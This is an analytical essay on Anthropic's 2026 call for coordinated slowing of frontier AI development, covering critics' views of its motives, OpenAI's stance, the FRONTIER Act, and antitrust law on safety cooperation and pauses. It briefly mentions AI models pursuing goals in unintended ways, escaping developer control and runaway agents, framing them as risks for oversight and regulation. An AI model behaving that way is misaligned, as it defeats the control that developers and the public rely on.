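Under the November principles, officials could stop Anthropic from training or using its own models. A cartel would want to set the pace itself, so it would be strange for one to ask for this unless it expected the officials to be on its side.

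### The dispute over Anthropic's motives

According to Fortune (2026), Sacks wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks himself considers it "too powerful to centralize". Amodei rejected this sort of choice in a public exchange with the investor Gavin Baker in August. He thought people in Silicon Valley were too quick to equate regulation with regulatory capture. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

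He also argued that pacing, like Anthropic's other proposals, would favour smaller competitors. The version Anthropic preferred would restrain the best models but not those of companies that were catching up, so it would hurt the leading labs and help their challengers, including those that release open models. This is hard to reconcile with his September essay, in which he wrote that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have had different rivals in mind. In a joint slowdown, Anthropic would not lose ground to OpenAI, which would also slow down, but it could lose ground to smaller companies that did not. How much it would lose depends on whether any of them are close enough to catch up.

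Amodei has since answered Erickson's complaint about product liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a November passage in which Amodei wrote that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that complying with regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. This counts in Amodei's favour by Erickson's reasoning about what liability costs a large developer.

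Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill among members of Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) thought the draft read as though Anthropic's business interests had won out over its concern for safety. He found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. The draft would have let evaluators certify themselves and overridden several state laws on frontier AI. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer. According to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, the draft did not tell the court to consider how releasing the model would harm the public.

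Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft translated the June framework and did not include everything the company wanted. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become legislation. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thought that a company offering these terms as a starting point would probably accept a bad compromise. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

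The draft does not fit Ferguson's theory very well either. He feared burdensome rules that would keep newcomers out, but audits by self-certified evaluators would probably be cheap for everyone. It seems more likely that, as Hashim suggests, Anthropic wanted to protect itself from officials because the government had previously targeted it. That motive is still self-interested, but it has little to do with excluding competitors. By the end of November Amodei was asking for licensed testers and wanted states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas.

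David Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, makes a different case against Anthropic, because he accepts that Amodei believes what he says. (Stan noted that the consumers who sued over the alleged slowdown also do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.) *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf thinks all of the proposals benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require tests and audits that it already carries out. He also thinks Anthropic would revise any proposal that got in its way. He wrote in *...Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned".

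Karpf's "cannot" is too strong. In the payoff table, each company does better in a joint slowdown than in a race, and the slowdown may well be safer too. People suspect a cartel because a slowdown could be in Anthropic's interest. But Karpf is right about the case where a company could get a payoff of 4 by racing while its rival slowed down. The company's moral concerns would then conflict with its commercial interests, and a sincere chief executive would face the same temptation as any other.

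Karpf objects more specifically to the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that threat, Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal. He also asks who would pay them. If they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desk, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, which would make them reluctant to offend it.

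Some of this criticism is unfair to Amodei. Karpf wrote that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, but the September essay had already called on governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies. A legal requirement would answer the comparison with banks, but it would answer the question about salaries only if it also settled who employed the evaluators and whether they could later work for the companies they had inspected.

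Anthropic has since slowed down a little without waiting for its rivals. Stanton reported that it now waits 14 days after training each model before letting that model do research on improving future ones, and that it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. By slowing down first, it risked getting the payoff of 1 in the table.

The risk was probably small. Lifland estimated that the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress. He put the delay from the postponed training at two or three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. These estimates measure delays in AI capabilities rather than lost revenue, but they suggest that Anthropic has not yet faced the kind of sacrifice that Karpf expects would change its mind.

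## Why others say no exemption is needed

Soon after Amodei's September essay, David Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. A company can slow down alone without permission, but Amodei was asking how rivals could slow down together.

Other opponents of an exemption take cooperation more seriously. OpenAI and many antitrust lawyers think existing law already allows for it. Some industry critics, including Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, Lina Khan, want binding public rules so that safety does not depend on what companies arrange among themselves.

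### OpenAI's position

OpenAI was already calling for joint standards when Amodei published his essay. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, set out its plans on 9 September 2026 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wanted Congress to make safety requirements mandatory, and said OpenAI would meanwhile develop standards with other frontier labs "with or without government support". He proposed starting with monitoring for models that pursue their goals in ways people did not intend. The post did not mention antitrust.

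On 15 September, the day Ferguson spoke at Georgetown, Lehane said that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic was therefore cooperating with its rivals while its chief executive, Amodei, asked for legal protection. This is consistent because Amodei wanted the waiver only for certain conversations, which the companies may have avoided.

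Lehane offered two precedents, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). Airlines can share sensitive information to coordinate on safety, and the Obama administration made clear that companies could share information to defend themselves against cyberattacks.

Neither precedent goes as far as a slowdown. An airline that warns its rivals about a faulty part still flies as many planes as before. When three airlines wanted to cut flights together in 1971, they got the Civil Aeronautics Board's permission. The cybersecurity example is also weaker support for OpenAI because Congress passed an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats in 2015, a year after the Justice Department and the FTC issued their reassurance. The reassurance may have been legally sufficient, but Congress apparently thought companies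 would share more if they also had an exemption.

OpenAI's plans go beyond sharing information. In his post, Lehane called for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop". An agreement among three labs to stop at a certain point would be close to the joint slowdown whose legality lawyers dispute. Lehane also said governments should set these limits, which would avoid the problem. His claim that nobody needs a waiver is therefore more convincing for monitoring than for an agreement to stop development.

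Altman wrote that pacing is not stopping, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). The consumers who sued on 18 September built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Stan reports that it includes both Altman's refusal to wait for a waiver and Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would require one. The plaintiffs still have to prove that an agreement existed, but a company that goes ahead without an exemption has to defend such cases on the facts, which can take years even if it wins.

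OpenAI's approach would not satisfy smaller developers either. Yildirim reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, objected that "market-dominant" labs wanted to define the industry's safety standards and called the plan "a cartel by another name". He was attacking the request to relax competition rules, but three large labs could write a standard that suited them without asking for an exemption.

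### The FRONTIER Act

OpenAI also wants the law to require outside checks on developers. It backs the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. OpenAI had called many provisions of their earlier proposals "thoughtful and worthy of support". The bill's requirements grow with the size of the developer, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan:

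- A frontier developer, which has trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, would publish a report on the abilities and risks of each new frontier model it releases.
- A large frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows the framework.
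- A very large frontier developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also hire a licensed verification organisation to assess its precautions continuously.

The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk. The bill counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and if the model contributed in one of several listed ways, such as by escaping its developer's control. A verifier that found such a risk imminent would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

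The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, though the secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. A developer that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also require verifiers to report their funding sources, and would revoke the licence of any that lost its independence from the AI industry. This partly addresses David Karpf's worry about evaluators who depend on the companies they inspect, though he might still object that each developer would hire its own verifier.

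Trahan's summary of the bill lists no antitrust provision, and the bill probably does not need one, since labs that obey government orders are not agreeing with each other. But the secretary could suspend only a model that posed an imminent danger. Amodei wants developers to slow down before their models become that dangerous, and the bill would not set a pace for the industry. It could replace part of the agreement he has in mind, mainly the checking, but not the slowdown.

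Supporters also argue that the spending thresholds spare small companies from what a statement released by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office calls "unnecessary federal red tape". LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. On 15 September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune told reporters that getting anything done on AI in the near term would be "challenging". Until Congress acts, OpenAI is relying on voluntary cooperation and state laws.

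### What antitrust lawyers think

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, supports OpenAI's reading of the law. He argues that frontier developers have more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests. He describes four existing routes that offer different degrees of legal protection and outside oversight.

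The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires "slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities", which goes further than sharing information. In the answers, which the Chamber published in November 2026, most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful.

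One respondent admitted that without an exemption, fear of legal trouble might discourage useful cooperation, but saw "little reason to clutter the law with bespoke exceptions" and suggested using a standard-setting organisation instead. Another doubted that Congress could write a coherent exemption or that today's antitrust agencies would do much better. A third thought agencies could withdraw outdated guidance more easily than Congress could repeal an outdated law. At least one respondent would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

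The canvass is weaker evidence than its lopsided result suggests. The Chamber published the answers without names, so readers cannot tell which experts advise AI companies or their rivals. Respondents also had to choose between saying that no exemption is needed and saying that "an exemption or guidance" is needed. Neither option clearly fit the most common view, which was that guidance is needed but an exemption is not. One respondent with that view leaned towards the first option, while another with much the same view voted for the second.

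That second respondent also raised a legal objection. Saying that existing law can accommodate a slowdown implies that agencies or courts would weigh lost competition against safety, which a Supreme Court decision arguably forbids. If so, a company could not rely on current law to excuse an agreement that actually reduced competition, and guidance could not fix the problem because agencies cannot overrule the Supreme Court.

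### The tools that already exist

Companies that want more certainty than a lawyer's opinion provides have several options that each reduce some of the legal risk, but none removes the risk of a private lawsuit.

| Tool | What it gives a company | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's current view on whether it would sue | Cases by the FTC, states and private plaintiffs |
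| FTC advisory opinion | The commission's advice, with some protection for relying on it | Cases by the Justice Department, states and private plaintiffs |
| Research venture law | The rule of reason and, after notice, no triple damages | Lawsuits by anyone, on those gentler terms |
| Standards law | The same benefits for the standard-setting organisation | Triple damages for the companies that take part |
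| Agency guidelines | A picture of how the agencies analyse agreements | Lawsuits by anyone, including the agencies |

A business review letter is the Justice Department's answer to a company that asks whether the department would challenge a plan. The company must ask before carrying out the plan, describe it in writing, and hand over the relevant documents. Officials may ask for more or make their own enquiries. The department can then say it has no present intention to sue, warn that it might, or decline to answer. It normally publishes the request and its reply.

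The letter describes the department's intentions only on the day it is written, so the department can still sue later. However, the department says it has never brought a criminal case over conduct it cleared this way when the company disclosed everything. For executives who fear prison, that record may matter more than anything else in the letter. Private plaintiffs can still sue and may learn about the plan from the letter, although a court might find the department's reasoning persuasive.

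The process can also take months, a long time in an industry where some labs release several models a year. One of the Chamber's respondents asked for "prompt (!)" replies. In March 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests about public health work on Covid-19 within seven days of receiving the information they needed.

The Justice Department might at least be willing to listen. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* reports that the department's antitrust chief, Assefi, said he was open to "creative solutions" when companies invoke national security and competition with China. Asked about reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were jointly resisting Chinese attempts to copy their models, he would not discuss the case but said his division monitors such things in AI. He neither approved the cooperation nor tried to stop it, so his answer gives companies little guidance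 on whether it is allowed.

An FTC advisory opinion works in much the same way, but it can come from either the commissioners or their staff. The commissioners may answer a question that is new and important or of significant public interest. If they later change their minds, they will not proceed against a company that relied on their advice in good faith, disclosed all the facts and stopped promptly when told to. Staff can answer other questions, but their advice does not bind the commissioners. Because the FTC's chairman has already advised deep suspicion, an AI company might prefer to ask the Justice Department.

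The law on research ventures offers more protection in court. Congress passed it in 1984 to encourage competitors to do research together, and later extended it to joint production. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, which requires them to consider its benefits to competition. If the partners also notify both agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual losses, plus interest and costs. A company that caused $100 million in losses would then owe that amount, plus interest and costs, instead of the $300 million it might otherwise owe.

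Three labs could probably use this law to build a shared facility that tests whether models can help make biological weapons, but they could not use it to agree on a slowdown. The statute does not cover an agreement that restricts the partners' other research, unless the restriction is needed to prevent misuse of the venture's confidential information. A promise by each lab to train its own models more slowly would restrict that other research.

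A standard-setting organisation publishes technical rules for an industry, often about safety. Since 2004 the law has given such organisations the same protections if they notify the agencies and follow fair procedures, such as admitting all interested parties, balancing their interests and hearing appeals. But Congress deliberately did not extend these protections to the companies that take part. If OpenAI and Anthropic used a standard-setting organisation to exclude a rival, the organisation might owe single damages while the two companies owed triple.

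This has happened in other industries, and one of the Chamber's respondents warned of a "long history" of anticompetitive standards that companies defended as safety measures. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote an influential fire safety code and vote against allowing plastic conduit, which lost by four votes. The court refused to protect the steel company that led the effort from antitrust liability, although the company had argued that plastic conduit was dangerous in a fire. An AI standards body might avoid this problem if the largest labs could not outvote everyone else.

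These tools cover most of the forms of cooperation Felstead had listed as useful: joint safety testing, sharing information and pooling resources. They are poorly suited to an agreement on pace.

### The missing guidelines

The remaining tool in the table, guidelines on how the agencies assess collaborations between competitors, does not currently exist. The Justice Department and the FTC published such guidelines in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement, saying that the law and the economy had changed too much for the guidelines to be reliable. The FTC approved the withdrawal by three votes to two, with Khan, then the chair, in favor and Ferguson against.

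The old guidelines included "safety zones", in which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration. One covered joint research if at least three other independent groups were able and likely to do similar research. If the United States had exactly five frontier labs, two could have worked together within the zone, because three others would have remained. A collaboration between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have left only two, so it would have fallen outside the zone. That would not have made it illegal, but the agencies would have had to look at it more closely. The zones never covered agreements that fall under the per se rule.

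The agencies have since begun work on a replacement. On 23 February 2026 they asked the public whether to issue new guidance, according to a comment from the Mercatus Center. The former FTC general counsel who wrote the comment called the inquiry "timely and welcome". The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which generally favours free markets over regulation, also welcomed it in a May comment. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the update as still under way, and the agencies do not appear to have published new guidelines since.

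This gap weakens OpenAI's case somewhat. An article in Lawfare raised the same concern as Felstead, that fear of enforcers deters useful cooperation, and suggested clearer guidance or a law that creates safe harbours for safety work. That fear evidently did not stop OpenAI and its rivals from working together for several weeks. But they can afford excellent lawyers, and nobody outside the companies knows which subjects those lawyers told them to avoid. A startup with one lawyer might well avoid such cooperation altogether.

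New guidelines could ease that kind of fear with little effort. The agencies could state, for example, that they do not object when one lab warns another about a dangerous flaw. Private plaintiffs could still sue, but they would struggle to show that such a warning harmed competition. Guidelines would help less with a slowdown, because the companies would have more to fear from a court than from the agencies.

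### Public rules instead of private agreements

Khan objects to companies policing themselves, whether or not antitrust law allows it. On 4 October 2026, days after AI leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House, she called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She compared the accord to what social media companies did a decade earlier, when, by her account, they suggested that existing laws no longer applied to their new technology and offered to police themselves.

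Khan did not discuss the antitrust exemption in the remarks that ABC News reported. Her argument is still relevant to it, because an exemption would also release AI companies from a law that applies to everyone else. Her argument is relevant to OpenAI's approach too, because an agreement among labs would be self-regulation even if courts found it lawful.

Amodei and Lehane partly agree with her, since both want binding rules. Lehane wrote that industry standards should complement mandatory federal safeguards, not replace them. They differ with her mainly over what companies should do until Congress passes such rules, and how much anyone should trust the companies until then.

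Hanley and Rao addressed this interim period in the Washington Monthly on 7 October. They call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they also set out to show how to structure AI safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". They seem to agree with OpenAI that companies can hold some talks without an exemption, but to trust the companies far less. OpenAI wants the labs to lead the work. Hanley and Rao seem to think the labs are using safety as a pretext, so they would be unlikely to let the labs decide how the talks are structured.

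Rivals who meet to discuss a dangerous model may also learn about each other's plans. Trade associations take standard precautions against this. A lawyer attends each meeting, members keep to a written agenda, and nobody discusses prices or future products. If members need to compare sensitive figures, an outsider can collect them and circulate only the combined results.

These precautions suit talks about how to test a model or contain a runaway agent. They are harder to apply to talks about pace, because a lab that agrees to slow down will want to know when its rivals plan to train and release their next models, and a careful lawyer would advise against sharing that information. Independent evaluators could check each lab's plans and tell the others only whether it had kept its promise. That would limit what the rivals learned, but they would still have agreed to slow down.

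Khan, Hanley and Rao agree with Ferguson more about the exemption than about regulation. Ferguson was alarmed partly because the companies were asking for regulation, whereas Khan worries that they face too little. "Congress needs to legislate," she said, pointing to the country's long history of regulating railroads, medicines and nuclear power. One of the Chamber's respondents similarly rejected an exemption and called for rules that would apply before any harm occurred, arguing that the major developers had shown they could not be relied on to prevent it.

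Khan wants AI companies investigated but does not expect Ferguson to fill the gap. Shortly after the FTC confirmed a broad investigation into whether AI companies had deceived or harmed consumers, she advised taking it with "a huge grain of salt" because Ferguson had said plainly that President Trump decides what the agency does.

Ferguson could cite one of Khan's own examples, the railroads, in his favor. Congress began regulating them in 1887 to protect their customers. In 1948 it also let them set rates together, free from antitrust law, as long as the regulator approved their agreements. The railroads ended up with both regulation and an exemption, much as Ferguson fears AI companies might. Khan could reply that Congress regulated the railroads for sixty years before it gave them the exemption, and that it didn't have to do so.

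## Would an agreement to slow AI development break antitrust law?

No American court has ruled on an agreement among AI developers to slow down. A judge would first ask whether the companies had made an agreement, and then whether it restricted output in a way that the per se rule forbids. If there was an agreement but the per se rule didn't cover it, the judge would apply the rule of reason, and the companies would want to argue that slowing down made people safer. That argument is weaker in court than it is elsewhere, mainly because of the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*.

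Felstead, a lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk, went through these steps in June 2026 and concluded that Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against a coordinated pause. He wants the government to make safety cooperation easier, so he has some reason to stress the obstacles. But he also opposes a general exemption for AI companies, and the decisions he relies on are well established.

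### Did the companies agree?

If Google and OpenAI each delay a model because they see the other doing so, they have not made the agreement that Section 1 requires, even if their customers lose as much as they would under a contract. Felstead cites *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which consumers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The head of one company had said publicly that moving into a neighbour's territory might make quick money but would not be right. The Supreme Court still rejected the complaint, because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory and the consumers had not alleged facts that made an agreement plausible.

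An older decision, *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), is less favorable to AI companies. The manager of a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, with all eight names at the top, asking each to restrict cheaper cinemas. Nobody could prove that the distributors had discussed the request with each other. The court inferred an agreement because each distributor knew that the others had received the same letter and that the plan would work only if nearly all of them joined.

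An essay that asks rivals to slow down together, and that the rivals then publicly approve, looks somewhat like that letter. However, the distributors did what the letter asked. Public approval would be much weaker evidence of an agreement if the AI companies kept training models exactly as before.

The FTC can act even without an agreement, because the FTC Act covers invitations to collude that nobody accepts. In 2006 it brought such a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, which had used a conference call with stock analysts to tell its only major rival how their price war could end. Valassis settled. Amodei's essay would be an odd target for a similar case, since in it he asked the government for permission.

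### Is a slowdown an output restriction?

Felstead takes the rule on output from the U.S. Supreme Court's *NCAA v. Board of Regents of Univ. of Okla.* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport, barred its member colleges from appearing in televised football games more than six times in two years. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia belonged to a group that had negotiated a contract with another network for more appearances and money. When the NCAA threatened to discipline any college that took part, the two universities sued.

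The court wrote that such limits on price and output are ordinarily illegal per se. It made an exception for football and applied the rule of reason instead, because rival teams have to agree on some things, such as the rules of the game, before they have anything to sell. The court still struck the plan down because it had raised prices and reduced output without regard to what viewers wanted, and the NCAA had not met its heavy burden of justifying it.

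AI companies would have trouble getting the same exception, because a lab can build and sell a model without its rivals, as several already do, whereas a football team needs an opponent to play a match. The companies could argue instead that judges have too little experience with AI to condemn a pause without studying it. Courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements, but in 1982 the Supreme Court refused to make plaintiffs justify the rule again for every industry that had seen little antitrust litigation.

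The companies might have a stronger argument that a slowdown doesn't restrict output. They would sell as many subscriptions and answer as many questions as before, but their products would improve more slowly. Felstead would not accept this distinction, because his definition of an output restriction includes limits on developing products.

The closest precedent is probably a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. They had allegedly promised one another that none would install a new device before an agreed date. The department argued that rivals had stopped competing to improve a technology, which is also the objection to an AI slowdown. The carmakers settled, so no court decided whether the per se rule applied.

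It also matters whether the companies are producing anything together. Felstead quotes Judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote in 1985 that the rule of reason is the norm when cooperation "contributes to productivity through integration of efforts". Labs that built a shared testing centre could use this argument to defend a rule that none of them would release a model while the centre was examining it. They could not use it if they merely promised to train more slowly, because the promise would not support any joint project.

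A formal pause would therefore run a serious risk of being held per se illegal. Avoiding the per se rule might not help the companies much, since the NCAA avoided it and still lost.

### Does safety count as a justification?

Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can then offer a justification, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same thing.

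Suppose three labs agree to stop work for six months after a test finds that a new model can help design a dangerous virus. Subscribers sue and show that the models they paid for improved more slowly. The labs reply that the pause may have prevented an epidemic. Even if the judge believes them, preventing an epidemic does not count as a benefit to competition.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this kind of justification in the engineers' case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, shoddy work and endanger the public. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the country,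 and a trade association could not ask a court to decide otherwise for its own members. It held that the rule of reason does not support a defence that assumes "competition itself is unreasonable".

The court repeated this in the football case. The NCAA had argued that televised games would empty the stadiums, which amounted to saying that ticket sales needed protection from a rival product. The court was blunter in 2021, when the NCAA defended its limits on benefits for student athletes. It wrote that it had regularly rejected the argument that restraints should be excused because they serve important social purposes, citing the engineers' case as an example, and suggested that anyone who wanted different treatment should ask Congress.

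This strictness has a sensible reason. An expert who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce pointed out that if safety can excuse an agreement that harms competition, so can any other goal that is popular at the time. Antitrust judges would then have to weigh higher prices against cleaner air or safer bridges, and they have no special skill at this.

AI companies could argue that safety is something their customers want. A bank that buys an AI agent doesn't want it to leak account details, but cannot easily check that it won't. If a common safety rule made banks confident enough to buy agents, it would enlarge the market, which benefits competition. A federal appeals court was receptive to a similar argument in 1993, in the Justice Department's case against elite universities that had agreed to coordinate financial aid. The court told the trial judge to consider whether the agreement gave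 students more choice by making these universities affordable to more of them.

This approach works best for dangers to paying customers. It works badly for an epidemic or an attack on the power grid, because most of the victims would not be subscribers. Preventing such disasters would therefore be one of the companies' weakest legal arguments for slowing down, even though it is their best moral argument.

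### Is AI different?

Felstead allows that AI may be "different in kind" because the possible harm is catastrophic, widespread, and falls mostly on people who are not parties to any sale. He thinks a court might therefore view pauses more favorably if an outsider monitors them and they begin only when a model fails a test.

The scale of the possible harm is a better argument than harm to outsiders alone. A badly built bridge can kill people who never hired an engineer, and the engineers' society still lost. Licensing, building codes and lawsuits also protect the public from bad engineering, so a judge in 1978 could strike down the society's ban on price talks without leaving bridges unregulated. Congress has passed no comparable rules for frontier AI, and nobody could pay compensation for the worst outcomes that Amodei describes.

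The engineers' rule was also broader than its purpose required. It applied to simple projects and sophisticated clients as well as to complicated projects and naive clients. According to LexPlug's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, Justice Harry Blackmun agreed that the rule was illegal but worried that the majority had left too little room for professional rules with good purposes other than competition. He still thought the engineers' rule went too far. A pause that covered only models with a demonstrated dangerous ability would fit its purpose better.

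The Supreme Court could adopt Blackmun's view, or decide that it never meant its rule to cover a threat of this size. Trial judges have much less freedom because they must follow the majority. A judge might also reply that the absence of AI legislation is a problem for Congress to fix, which is roughly what the court said in 2021.

Safety might have more influence on the remedy. Judges normally consider the public interest before granting an injunction, and a judge who had heard credible evidence of danger might hesitate to order companies to abandon a pause. An injunction would only end the agreement, though, and each company would then be free to set its own pace. The public interest would not be a defence to a claim for damages.

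### Five kinds of cooperation

Companies can cooperate on safety in many ways that do not involve slowing down, and the legal risk varies a great deal:

| What the labs do | Does it limit what they build or sell? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share reports of security flaws | No | Low |
| Adopt a common testing standard | Only if they agree to act on the results | Low to moderate |
| Make separate public promises to slow down | Yes, but perhaps without an agreement | Low, unless the promises depend on each other |
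| Sign separate contracts with one auditor who can trigger pauses | Yes | Substantial |
| Sign a limit on capability growth | Yes | High |

The last three resemble versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). As Felstead describes it, the scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing or releasing similar models, and publishes no related research.
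3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only once they have met set safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to get developers to take part: public pressure, a signed agreement, separate contracts with a shared auditor, and a law, which would raise no Section 1 problem.

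A lab that warns a rival about a security flaw does not compete any less, so the warning itself carries little antitrust risk. It could raise an antitrust concern only if it also revealed competitively sensitive information, such as the release date of an unfinished model.

Even so, an article in Just Security says that the law is not clear enough for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs about security. Employees of leading developers have reportedly said the same off the record. These accounts are hard to check, and the labs have cooperated in some ways. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes both, announced an agreement to share information. ProMarket also reports plans for a centre through which AI companies could exchange information about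 security threats. Antitrust fears may therefore mostly affect informal contact between researchers, which would be the fastest way to spread news of an urgent flaw.

Labs could agree on a common standard for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks, much as carmakers use a common crash test. Courts generally judge such standards under the rule of reason. The antitrust risk is low if any developer can use the test and each decides for itself what to do about a bad score.

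The antitrust risk rises if the labs also agree not to release a model that fails, since they would then be limiting output. But they would have a better defence than the NCAA, which claimed that its television plan kept teams evenly matched. The Supreme Court found that the plan followed no neutral standard and was not even arguably tailored to that purpose. A published test for a specific danger could be both neutral and tailored, though it might be neither if only the largest labs could afford to run it.

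**Separate public promises** are Alaga and Schuett's voluntary version, in which developers face public pressure to pause but make no commitment to each other. Felstead sees little antitrust concern in this version. The 14-day wait that Anthropic imposed on itself in November is an example, because it applies whatever other companies do.

Anthropic's earlier statement is riskier, because it said that it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did so. One company can safely say this, but if four said it in turn, the companies or a jury might reasonably think that they had a deal. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to start helping that rival. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but under the charter it would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements", and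 Section 1 would apply to those.

Each lab could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, rather than with each other, and promise to pause if the auditor reports that any lab's model has failed. Felstead considers this more defensible than a signed pact between labs, especially if the auditor is independent and has no discretion over the results. But he points out that one company's failure would still hold back another company's products.

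Courts have treated separate contracts as a single agreement before. In the 1990s, Toys "R" Us persuaded several toy makers, one by one, to stop selling their most popular toys to discount warehouse clubs. Each was reluctant unless its rivals did the same, and the retailer passed assurances between them. In 2000, a federal appeals court agreed with the FTC that the toy makers had in effect made an agreement with each other. An AI auditor's contracts would make the link between labs even plainer, since each would mention the other labs' models.

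A small change to the contracts would reduce the risk considerably by requiring each lab to pause only when its own model failed. No lab's promise would then depend on another's. But the change would also remove Alaga and Schuett's third step, so a rival with a similar model could continue until its own model was tested.

Felstead thinks an agreement to pause carries considerable antitrust risk, because the companies would be agreeing to curtail research, development and supply. A signed limit on capability growth would probably be riskier, because it would apply even when nobody had found anything wrong. A pause begins only after a failed test and ends when developers meet the safety thresholds.

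It would also make the harm easy to measure. Felstead cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that the length of the software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. A plaintiff could show a jury that, at that rate, models would handle tasks eight times as long after a year, but only about 2.8 times as long if the labs agreed to let the length double every eight months.

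### Why a pause that works is easy to prove

Felstead argues that the same features that make a pause effective also prove that an agreement exists. A pause needs a commitment, a duty to notify the other labs, a way to verify that they have stopped, and consequences for a lab that cheats. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must also specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. If the labs put all of these terms in a contract, a plaintiff's lawyer would need much less time to find evidence of an agreement.

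The NCAA's television plan shows how such consequences work. When the colleges adopted their first plan in 1951, the University of Pennsylvania announced that it would televise all of its home games anyway. The NCAA declared it a member in bad standing, the four colleges due to play there that season refused to come, and Pennsylvania gave in. The plan might have collapsed without that punishment, which also made it clear that the colleges were not making independent decisions.

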